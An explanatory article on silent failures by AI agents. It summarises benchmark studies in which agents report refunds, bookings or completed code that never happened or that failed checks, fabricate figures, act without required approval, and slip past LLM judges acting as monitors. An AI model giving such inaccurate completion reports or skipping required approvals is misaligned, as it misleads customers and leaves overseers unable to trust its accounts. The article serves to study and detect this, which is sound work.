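# Silent failures in AI agent workflows, and agent outputs that let people see what changed

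## What a silent failure is, and why it is harder to catch than a crash

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as a command line, a database or a browser. Companies use agents to edit code, update customer records, issue refunds and run analyses, and one task can take dozens of steps that no person watches. When the agent finishes, it writes a short summary of what it did. A silent failure is a run that goes wrong but appears to succeed, so the person who asked for the work believes it was done.

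Suppose a support manager tells an agent, "Maria Lopez has moved, please change her delivery address to 14 Mill Road," and the company has two customers with that name. The agent might find both records, be unable to tell which one the manager means, and report an error saying it has not made the change. The manager then supplies a customer number, and the job takes another minute. Or the agent might pick the first search result, which belongs to the wrong Maria Lopez, write the new address into it, receive the database's confirmation, and report that Maria Lopez's address is now 14 Mill Road. The report is accurate for the record the agent changed, but that customer's next parcel will go to a house she has never lived in, and the customer who moved still has her old address on file.

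Real agents do something close to this. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes the habit in two of the models it tested on simulated office tasks, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. When a company name was missing from the database, they sometimes substituted a "similar" one and produced a plausible figure, although the right answer was zero.

### The terms

The harness is the ordinary code around the model that runs its tool calls, returns the results and keeps the log. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with every message, tool call and tool result. The completion report is the agent's closing account of its own work, and the end state is what the files, records or systems contain when the run is over. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the difference between the completion report and the end state with a flight booking. An agent can finish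 by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An artefact is anything a run leaves for inspection, such as a log, a screenshot or a test result.

An overt failure produces a crash, an error message, a refusal or an admission. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that Wu designed and runs, defines a silent failure as one whose signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. For example, the system's evening digest failed on two consecutive days with the alert "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". A backup model provider's free quota had run out, and the provider's response included that information, but three layers of software each dropped part of it on the way to the owner. Wu counts the failure as silent because nobody could have used the alert to fix the problem.

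A confident-wrong run is one that ends normally and reports success although its result is wrong. The second Lopez ending is an example. False success, a narrower term from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), means that the agent claims completion but the end state contradicts the claim. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it.

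An agent can also be confidently wrong after doing everything it claims to have done. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with APIs (the interfaces through which programs request data from one another) that return a well-formed response with a success status code but a wrong number. If an agent passes that number on, checking its trajectory for false claims about its actions won't reveal the error, because the agent did make the request and receive that answer.

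### What the silence costs

After a crash, someone sees the error, opens the log and finds the step that broke, usually while the files are still as the agent left them. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues that people can recover from an honest "the data is unavailable" but not from an invented figure, because they do not know that anything went wrong.

Wu's incidents stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code) and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour, and nearly all of them kept passing throughout. Wu estimates that people found roughly 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something like "this digest looks shallow". Unit tests found almost none, partly because any fault they caught never became a silent incident. The 70% is a rough guide at best, since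 it comes from one system whose owner classified the incidents together with Claude, which also drafted the paper. The delays are less open to interpretation, but they probably understate how long failures can stay silent, because the list excludes failures that nobody has found yet.

Meanwhile, other work builds on the error, even though each later step can work correctly. The billing system copies the wrong Maria Lopez's new address onto her invoices, a courier prints a label from it, and a second agent that checks for duplicate accounts now has a false reason to treat two people as living in different places. In one of Wu's incidents, a logging mistake put an "HTTP Error 400" message where a nightly job expected notes to summarise. The model in the next step turned the error text into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), and the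 system delivered it as a routine digest. The original fault was one malformed character, but it was hidden by several paragraphs of fluent prose about something else.

Evidence also gets lost over time. Unless the database keeps a history, the agent's update erased the wrong customer's old address, and other people may have edited the same record by the time a parcel goes missing. Sometimes the evidence is poor from the start. In Wu's 60-day incident, the operating system was blocking a backup to an external disk. The same block applied to the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty output, which the diagnostic script recorded as normal.

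### A sample of ten

In a hypothetical example, an agent carries out 100 runs and 10 fail, four overtly and six silently. The agent reports 96 runs as complete, so anyone who counts error messages will put the failure rate at 4% when it is really 10%. Checking a sample of those 96 runs could catch a silent failure only if the sample included one.

A reviewer now draws 10 of the 96 at random and inspects them. Of the 96, 90 are sound and six are wrong. The chance that the first draw is sound is 90 in 96. If it is, 89 sound runs remain among 95, and so on down to the tenth draw:

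90/96 × 89/95 × 88/94 × … × 81/87 ≈ 0.507

So the reviewer misses all six wrong runs about 51% of the time and comes away wrongly believing the agent is fine. On average, the sample contains 0.6 wrong runs. To push the chance of missing all six below 5%, the reviewer has to inspect 37 of the 96 runs, and even then will probably find only two or three of the wrong ones. The four overt failures can be found without inspecting any runs.

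The arithmetic also assumes that a reviewer who looks at a wrong run will recognise it as wrong. The later section on human review gives reasons to doubt this.

### Two older versions of the problem

Engineers of large computing systems met silent failure long before language models. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes such failures in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A cloud system copes well when a component stops completely, because a failure detector detects the stop and the work moves to a spare, but it copes badly when a component only partly works. Many detectors rely on a heartbeat, a small signal that a machine sends at intervals to show that it is running. If the part that handles requests jams while the part that sends heartbeats keeps working, the detector registers the machine as healthy even though customers get no service. In one type of incident on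 Azure, virtual machines lost most of their network connection, but their heartbeats kept arriving by another route, so no recovery began until a user complained.

Huang and colleagues define gray failure as a case where at least one user of a system notices a problem but the system's own monitor, which triggers repairs, detects none. They call this gap differential observability. Since users and the monitor can each either detect a problem or not, there are four possible cases.

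| | User sees no problem | User sees a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor sees no problem | No failure, or a fault too small to show | Gray failure: users suffer and no repair starts |
| Monitor sees a problem | Early warning: repair can start before users suffer | Crash or similar: repair starts soon |

With agents, the harness is often in the monitor's position. It records that each tool call returned without an error and that the run ended normally, which is about as informative as a heartbeat. The comparison with gray failure is imperfect, because gray failure requires a user who has already noticed something. After the Lopez run nobody has, so the case sits in the top left of the table until a parcel goes missing. Wu adds that when a server is half-broken, its monitor doesn't get a signal it needs, whereas a language model can give the person a fluent but false one. Wu considers this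 strictly worse, which seems right for anyone who sees only the completion report.

The person reading the agent's reports is in a similar position to people psychologists have studied in cockpits. Aviation incident reports already used the word "complacency" for a pilot's unjustified assumption that a system was in order. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested what produces it. Twenty-four adults worked on a simulated flight, steering and managing fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. There were 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. A red light came on when the computer caught one and fixed it. If the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the drifting needle and press a key.

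The computer's reliability stayed constant for half the participants. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of them and 9 of the 16 for the others. For the remaining participants, its reliability alternated between those two levels. Participants who had the alternating reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions the computer missed. Those who had constant reliability caught far fewer, and they did not fully recover even when the automation shut off near the end.

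In the experiment, people checked the automation less when its reliability stayed constant, and the groups with constant high and constant low reliability did not differ significantly. The researchers thought that people settle early on a view of how good the automation is and stop testing it if nothing disturbs that view. They also suspected that the effect would persist at reliabilities of 99% or more, well above the levels they tested.

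In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. When they had other work to do at the same time, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. A manager who reads completion reports between meetings is much closer to the divided-attention condition, although reading reports differs from watching gauges and the experiments cannot show how large the effect is for agents.

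### Reading a diff

If the completion report is the weak point, a natural remedy is to show the person the change itself. Programmers have done this for decades with the diff, a listing of exactly what someone added, removed or altered between two versions of a file. Suppose that a shop accepts returns for 30 days, that customers complain of refusals on the thirtieth day, and that an agent gets the job of fixing it. Its diff might look like this:

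```diff
@@ -41,3 +41,3 @@ def can_return(order, today):
     days = (today - order.shipped_on).days
-    if days < 30:
+    if days <= 30:
         return True
```

The numbers in the first line mean that the excerpt covers three lines starting at line 41 in both the old and new versions, and the text after them names the surrounding function. A minus sign at the start of a line marks it as removed, and a plus sign marks it as added. Lines with neither are unchanged, and the software prints them for context. Here the agent replaced "less than 30" with "less than or equal to 30", so an order now also qualifies on day 30.

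On sites such as GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, a diff like this normally arrives in a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes with a description. Someone reviews the pull request before merging it into the main version. If an agent wrote the description, it is another completion report. The diff does not depend on the agent's opinion of its own work, because ordinary software computes it from the two versions of the files.

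A diff shows what changed, but not whether the change was right. The example above is wrong if the shop's policy counts 30 days from delivery, because the code counts from shipping. A customer whose parcel spent five days in the post will still be refused 26 days after receiving it, because the code counts that as day 31. The mistake is in one of the unmarked lines, where a reviewer has least reason to look. The excerpt also wouldn't show a second copy of the rule in a file the agent never opened. An independent check, meaning a test that the agent neither wrote nor can alter, would expose the counting error. For example, someone could write a test from the shop's policy, using a parcel delivered 26 days ago after five days in the post.

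The same comparison works for stored records, where it is called a state diff. For the Lopez request, the diff would be one line showing a customer number, the old address and the new one. That line is enough to catch the error if the reader knows which customer number to expect, but the manager in the example knew only a name.

### How common silent failures are

Nobody has a good overall figure for how common silent failures are, partly because researchers count different things. Their percentages are therefore not interchangeable. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs, about one in six, but it counts code that passes its tests and is still insecure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that, of the runs in which a tool had returned faulty results, 6% to 26% ended in a confident fabrication. Advani's rates for false success,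 which the next section covers, are shares of failed runs and vary enormously between settings.

The larger difficulty is that recorded failures differ greatly by source. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 397 descriptions of agent failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, and sorted them into the same 65 types. Failures of outside tools and services make up 26.3% of the GitHub records and 2.8% of those from papers. Planning failures make up 0.7% of the GitHub records and 8.1% of those from papers. About 77% of the GitHub failures arose while the agent was carrying out its steps, compared with 31% of those in papers.

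Li and colleagues interpret their percentages as showing which failures each source makes visible. They warn against reading them as rates of failure among agents in use, and they don't treat the contrast as a gap between what researchers study and what goes wrong in practice. The contrast held when they reweighted the repositories, when they left out the ten largest, and when they restricted the literature to empirical studies of agents, but none of those checks can distinguish a failure that did not happen from one that nobody reported. A broken connection to an outside service produces an error message that a programmer can paste into a complaint, while a bad plan that leads to a plausible result produces no such message. The main collection is also a little old for this field because the searches ended in mid-2025, although 68 of 69 failures from later papers fitted the scheme.

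The GitHub figures probably undercount silent failures, because the search combined terms for agents with words such as "error", "timeout" and "crash". People can only describe a failure in those words once they have noticed it. Wu's collection has the opposite bias, since it includes only incidents with a silent phase, and it can't be used to calculate a rate without a total number of runs. Measuring the rate requires comparing the end state with the correct one in every run, including those the agent reported as complete. Few companies can do this for live work, because they would need to know the right answer in advance. Benchmark designers do know it, which is why the best measurements so far come from tests with simulated customers and refunds.

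## Customer-service agents that report actions that never happened

The best-known figures on false success come from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent being tested provides support. The customer asks for something like a refund or a flight change, and the agent replies and uses tools to work on the company's records. Each task specifies how the records should look at the end. After the conversation, a program scores the run 1 if the records match that specification and 0 if they don't, so an agent can't raise its score by claiming to have finished the task.

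Advani collected 9,876 full trajectories from the benchmark's public leaderboard, covering eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The records ended up wrong in 1,730 of these runs.

### Sorting the failures

Advani sorted the 1,730 failures by searching each closing message for phrases that signal completion ("successfully", "has been", "refund of $") and phrases that signal a problem or a handover ("I cannot", "unable to process", "shall I proceed"). A message with only completion phrases counts as a false success, and one with only problem or handover phrases counts as an honest failure. Messages with both or neither count as ambiguous.

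| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The percentages are shares of failed runs. In total, 616 runs were false successes, or about one in 16. In airline and retail, the rate was roughly one in ten.

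To check the labels, human annotators read 200 of the failed runs, half from each of the two main classes, and chose their own label before seeing the automatic one. The two labels matched 91.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86. GPT-5 labeled the same runs and agreed with the humans 83.5% of the time, less often than the phrase search did. The sample left out the ambiguous runs, though. If all 361 of those were false successes, the overall share would rise from 36% to 56%.

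The label is also ambiguous, because the phrase search shows only that the agent claimed to have done something and that the records ended up wrong. An agent that refunds the wrong item and truthfully says the item "has been refunded" gets the same label as an agent that refunded nothing. So the number of runs in which the reported action never happened is probably below 616. The customer is misled in both cases, but different checks would catch the two errors.

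False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30% to 35% for the two Anthropic models, 40% to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Because these are percentages of failures, a model that rarely fails can have a high percentage and still produce few false successes. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its working before it replies. Advani inspected the working and found that it mostly contained arguments for why the action should have succeeded, when a lookup would have settled the question. This finding from one model doesn't show that reasoning makes the problem worse in general.

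### When the customer can check

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, and the simulated customer has to rely on what the agent says about the result. In the telecom tasks, the customer also controls part of the system and can check its state. If an agent claims to have fixed a customer's phone and the phone still doesn't work, the customer can say so before the conversation ends. Advani found only 15 false successes among the 442 telecom failures.

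Advani hypothesizes that the telecom rate is lower because agents make fewer false claims, or get away with fewer, when the customer can contradict them. Tau2-bench can't establish this, since only one of its domains lets the customer check, and that domain differs from the others in other ways. Telecom tasks involve troubleshooting devices, whereas the others involve bookings and refunds. Agents also succeeded at 89% of telecom tasks, against 78% in the other two domains. The phrase lists lean towards words like "refund" and "reservation", so they may have missed some telecom cases, but this can't account for much of the gap. Even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the airline figure. Establishing the cause would take an experiment in which agents did the same tasks with and without a customer who could check.

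### The same pattern without closing messages

Labels that depend on wording could be criticized for mostly measuring wording, so Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in simulated personal apps for email, payments, shopping and music. AppWorld agents write code and record a status of "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Unit tests then check what changed in the apps. A false success here is a run recorded as a "success" that fails its tests, so identifying one doesn't require interpreting a sentence.

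Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". The runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which date from around 2024 and are much weaker than current models, so the figure is weak evidence of how often today's agents report success after failing.

The share also depends on which runs are counted. AppWorld's published results cover four agent designs, two of which always record "success" when they finish, whatever happened. Advani excluded those two, which would have raised the share, and kept the two that sometimes report failure. Advani also excluded 1,042 runs from the remaining designs that stopped without recording any status. If all of those runs failed and are counted as failures without a false claim, the share drops to about 49%. Advani's tables imply that about 71% of the 2,014 runs these two designs recorded as "success"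 failed the tests, which is perhaps the most useful figure for someone reading the status field.

### Why a second model missed them

Nobody at a company can read thousands of transcripts a day, so a common substitute for human review is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the run and decides whether it succeeded. Advani tested five judges on tau2-bench runs and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. For example, if two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two true ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the false success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

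| Judge | Whole run | No closing message | Requests and tool records only | Whole run plus answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

No judge got above 0.65 in any condition. Advani's explanation is that confident language misleads them. Three of the judges gave runs with completion phrases a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 lower on average than runs with admissions of failure, regardless of the real outcome. If that were the whole story, hiding the closing message should fix it. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini somewhat, did almost nothing for Llama and slightly hurt DeepSeek-R1. Removing everything the agent wrote, so that only the customer's requests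 and the tool calls and results remained, didn't rescue the judges either. (Each comparison rests on about 200 runs, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.)

The last column is the most surprising because the answer key listed the actions the agent should have taken, so judges should only have had to check whether those actions appeared in the run. The prompt may partly explain the result. It instructed judges to output only a verdict and a confidence, even in a further condition that asked them to go through the run turn by turn. The three models that don't reason before answering had little room to do that analysis.

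Advani also trained a much simpler classifier on the same problem. It counts the words and pairs of words in a run, gives more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and learns from labelled examples which of them go with false success. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs for a person to check, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half its flags were false alarms. The paper reports 13% for the best judge, but on a set in which nearly half the runs were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's set. Adjusting the judge's result to the classifier's mix raises it only to about 16%, still far below the classifier's 72%.

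However, the way Advani built the labels probably helps the classifier. In some customer-service tasks the right outcome is a refusal, such as when a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the rules don't allow them to cancel. A correct refusal ends with a phrase like "I cannot", which by definition no false success contains. The classifier can use this as a shortcut, and "i cannot", "to a human" and "transfer to" are among its ten strongest signals. A judge assessing whether the agent completed the customer's task may mark a correct refusal as incomplete. Advani found that the classifier's performance barely changed without the 30 strongest signals and stayed high without the closing message, which is evidence against the shortcut being the main explanation. But those results are close to the ones from a random split, in which the same tasks occur in training and testing. The classifier also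 transfers badly between domains, with its AUROC falling to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the other way round.

### Judges that check each step

A more careful experiment shows how a judge can seem to detect errors that it cannot see. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk with a scripted agent that always follows the procedure. He made faulty copies of its runs by changing one step in each. In one kind, the agent issues a refund without checking that the order is eligible, but its reply to the customer stays word for word the same.

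A judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot distinguish such a copy from the original. For the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type, and it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. A company that tested this judge only on runs it knew to be faulty would not discover that the flags fail to separate these runs from correct ones.

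The same model did far better when Mohammadi showed it every step and told it to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults of those four types and none of 100 correct runs. But it usually missed invented promises and actions, the faults that matter most here. In 50 other runs, Mohammadi left the procedure intact and added one of four such inventions to the final reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." The model caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. In the subscription example, it went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92, although no step involved a subscription.

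Mohammadi also had a language model run the customer-service desk for 60 episodes. A rule-based checker found 13 bad episodes, but the step-checking judge caught only six. In the other seven, the agent looked up the order, took no further action, and sent the customer a reply that read as if the problem had been resolved.

These judges were small models. The main one was Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, and a smaller one, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, was useless because it flagged 397 of 400 runs. Advani's judges are also old, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Newer models would probably do better, but the tests of newer judges considered here measure slightly different things. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) gave GPT-5 the company's policy, the task's answer and the full transcript, and asked it to find violations. They checked 131 of the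 runs it flagged and confirmed 94% to 95%. That is encouraging, but they didn't count the violations it missed, which matter most for silent failures. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to check whether simulated customers had made up facts. The two models agreed with human reviewers on 77% and 80% of 120 sampled messages.

LLM judges of phone-operating agents fail in a related way. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that accept a screen because it resembles the right one, or overlook a condition such as "cheapest". Judges also reject successful runs when the change doesn't show on screen.

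### Checking the records directly

The alternative is to inspect the records instead of what the run looks like. Li, Ko and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a test environment for this called ThinkingBox, with 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consultancy. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who wants a quiet room, away from lifts and ice machines. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty, which the traveller would discover at check-in.

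For this task, the records start with an empty list and an open support ticket. To pass, the run must end with the request on the booking and the ticket solved with the right resolution code. The software compares a hash, a short fingerprint, of the complete final records with the hash of the expected ones, so a single stray change also fails the run, but the order of the agent's actions doesn't matter. For 30 of the tasks, an LLM judge also answers a narrow question about the reply, such as whether the agent told the traveller that a quiet room depends on availability.

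Li, Ko and colleagues ran every model 20 times on every task. Five of their 18 models are in this table.

| Model | Success in a single run | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same success rate, but Claude Opus 5 had almost twice as many tasks that it passed on every run. This difference matters when deciding how closely to supervise an agent. About 62% of Claude Opus 5's failed runs came from the 106 tasks it never got right, so a company could find many of those tasks by testing and give them to people. About 14% of Kimi-K3's failed runs came from tasks it never got right. The rest came from tasks it got right at least once, so a manager who sees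 it do a task correctly learns rather little about whether it will succeed next time.

The researchers then examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models to see how many would have passed a weaker check. In 81% of them, the agent had made at least one call to a tool that changes records and had ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no error, so a harness that checked only for those signals would have passed them. These percentages are not rates of false success, because an agent can end normally by explaining that it couldn't help.

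In the records, 25% of the failed runs were missing an expected change, and 43% contained a change that the task didn't call for. The extra changes are worrying because a customer who asks for a refund and receives it has no reason to ask what else the agent altered.

The most common sign of trouble in the traces was a tool error or failed lookup from which the agent never recovered. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked. Such unrecovered errors account for about 80% of failures on average across models. This figure may overstate the importance of tool errors, because the sorting procedure checks for them first and assigns each failed run to only one category.

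### A refund as a state diff

Suppose Dana Fox returns a $120 coat. The shop keeps a 10% restocking fee, so it owes her $108 on her card. The agent looks up the order and tries to issue the refund, but the payment tool returns an error. The agent then adds $108 of store credit to her account, marks the coat as returned, closes the ticket and writes: "Your refund of $108 has been processed to your card."

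| Record | Before | After | Expected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card refunds on the order | none | none | $108 added | none |
| Store credit | $0 | $108 | none | $108 added |
| Coat | delivered | returned | delivered → returned | delivered → returned |
| Support ticket | open | solved | open → solved | open → solved |

The first row is missing a change, and the second has one that nobody asked for. A check that only added up what the shop had given Dana would pass, because the total is $108, the right amount. A check that only looked for a closed ticket would also pass.

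An ordinary diff would list the store credit, the coat and the ticket but not the card refund, so a reviewer would have to notice that the refund was missing. If the software shows the expected changes alongside the actual ones, the missing refund gets its own row.

Live work has no list of expected changes, but the agent's completion report can partly substitute for one. The agent reported a card refund of $108, and ordinary software can look for a record of it. This check works without knowing what Dana was owed, and it would also expose the quiet-room failure. It would not catch an agent that forgot the restocking fee, refunded $120 and accurately reported doing so. To catch that mistake, the software or the reviewer needs the shop's policy. Advani recommends checking the run directly against the environment for high-stakes work, and would use the word-counting classifier only to choose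 which runs people look at.

### Right records, wrong procedure

An agent can also break the rules during a run and still leave exactly the expected records, which Cao and colleagues call corrupt success. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, four times per task. GPT-5 then judged every run on whether the agent had obeyed the policy, described it correctly, done what it said it did, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. A run that reached the right end state counted as a success only if it passed all six checks.

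Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed this test. In retail, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%, so Kimi-K2-Thinking overtook Mistral-Large-3. The range depends on a strict standard, under which one unanswered question disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised cancellation does. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and it came out best. Still, some of the violations are serious even under a looser standard. In one run, Kimi-K2-Thinking rebooked a passenger on the right flights but told him that the second one left at 5:00 PM, when the tool had returned 23:00.

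In another case, a customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, and then transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a "Gold member". The run got full marks on the benchmark because the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. With no change to the database, a state diff of the run is empty too. But the colleague would have assumed the agent had verified her Gold status, and might well have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

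Procedural violations show up in a state diff if the procedure leaves a record. In Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a traveller wants to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only after a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B made the switch without approval, refunded money and truthfully told the traveller it was done. A diff would show the missing approval as clearly as Dana's missing refund if the company stores approvals in its database, but not if managers approve things by talking to each other.

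### When the expected state is wrong

End-state checks can score an agent wrongly when the expected end state is wrong. Cao and colleagues found a tau-bench task in which a customer with a family emergency tries to cancel a ticket that the rules don't allow her to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused, then offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy permits. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking and got full marks. If it had made the booking, it would have scored 0, because the task's writer had assumed that the database shouldn't change. ThinkingBox's exact comparison could produce the same kind of error. Its designers removed tasks with ambiguous goals and required each task to have at least one valid solution, but a task can have another valid solution that nobody thought of. This may be why a strong model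 never passes some of the tasks.

An agent's actions are harder to verify in a live system than in a benchmark. ThinkingBox gives every run its own copy of the records, so any change must come from the agent. In a working company, a colleague may edit Dana's account during the same two minutes, and a before-and-after comparison will mix the two sets of changes unless the database logs who made each one. The records may also be wrong. If the refund tool had worked, the shop's database would show "refunded $108", but this means only that the shop sent an instruction to its payment provider. The provider might reject it an hour later, long after the agent's run had ended, because Dana's card has expired, and only the provider's records would show the rejection.

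## Coding agents that report unfinished work as complete

Code is harder to check than a refund, which a program can verify by comparing a few database records with the right answer. If a programmer asks an agent to add a feature to a database engine, the agent may work for an hour, change dozens of files and report that the feature is complete. But the new code may still fail on inputs that neither the programmer nor the agent has tried.

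In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) built a benchmark from long jobs of this kind and studied what agents report when they fail. It has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests, or steps, about one body of code, with 574 steps in total. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1, then upgrades it to 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5. It gets two to four hours for each step and starts from whatever it left from the previous step, including mistakes.

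When the agent stops, a program called a verifier rebuilds the software from its source code and tests it. A step passes only if every check succeeds. For Lua 5.4, the verifier runs the language's official test suite and programs whose correct output the researchers recorded from the standard interpreter. Agents often get some public tests to use while they work, but in most tasks they can't see the tests that decide the result.

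Nine models attempted every task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps but got through a whole chain without a failed step in only 18.5% of attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks were never completed by any model. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one, although some of that gap must come from some tasks being hard throughout.

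### How failed steps end

Lack of time explains few of the failures. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the allowed time and left more than an hour unused. Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro were the exceptions, running out of time in 39% and 24% of their failed steps. When a model passed a step in some sessions and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long.

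To find out why the agents stopped, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the agents' final messages in a sample of 2,157 steps. They withheld which model had written each message and whether the step had passed. These are the results for the failed steps.

| How the agent ended a failed step | Share |
|---|---|
| Reported the step complete and named no shortcoming | 52% |
| Named a failing check or missing feature and stopped anyway | 26% |
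| Gave the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |
| Left no final report | 19% |

The agents that named a gap and stopped had a median of 66 minutes left. It is odd that they stopped with so much time left, but a programmer who reads their reports knows where to look. The 52% are the silent failures. The labels seem consistent, since a second, independent round of labelling on 209 of the steps agreed with the first 94.5% of the time.

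Some of the 52% are true statements, because the benchmark's standard for passing is strict. The first step of one task has 1,166 test cases, and an agent that gets one of them wrong fails the step. An error from an earlier step can also make a later step fail even when the new work is sound. In about a fifth of the steps, the agent has to make existing code faster. In 88.2% of the failures on those steps, the code produced the right output but was not faster than the researchers' own solution. When an agent reports having made such code faster, the report is usually true.

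### What a clean report is worth

Call a report clean if the agent says the step is complete and names no shortcoming. Agents gave clean reports after 73% of passed steps and 52% of failed ones. Since 65% of all steps failed, 1,000 typical steps would divide like this:

| | Clean report | Any other ending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 338 | 312 | 650 |
| Passed | 256 | 94 | 350 |
| Total | 594 | 406 | 1,000 |

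A programmer who has just read a clean report is somewhere in the first column, where 338 of the 594 steps failed. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once someone has seen its effect, expresses the same calculation:

P(failed | clean) = (0.52 × 0.65) / (0.52 × 0.65 + 0.73 × 0.35) ≈ 0.57

A clean report should lower the programmer's estimate of the chance of failure only from 65% to 57%. The drop is small because agents write clean reports after 52% of failed steps, compared with 73% of successful ones. A clean report therefore multiplies the odds of failure by 0.52/0.73, or about 0.71. For a clean report to lower the chance of failure to 5%, agents would have to write one after only about 2% of their failed steps.

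The 57% figure is specific to this benchmark, where most steps fail. In easier work with a 10% failure rate and the same reporting habits, an agent's report that the work is complete would lower the chance of failure to about 7%. The programmer would be right to feel fairly safe, but mainly because the work was easy.

Models also differ in how informative their reports are. The last column of the next table, calculated from the first two, is the factor by which a clean report multiplies the odds of failure.

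| Model | Steps that failed | Failed despite a clean report | Effect on the odds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% | × 0.47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% | × 0.59 |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% | × 0.74 |
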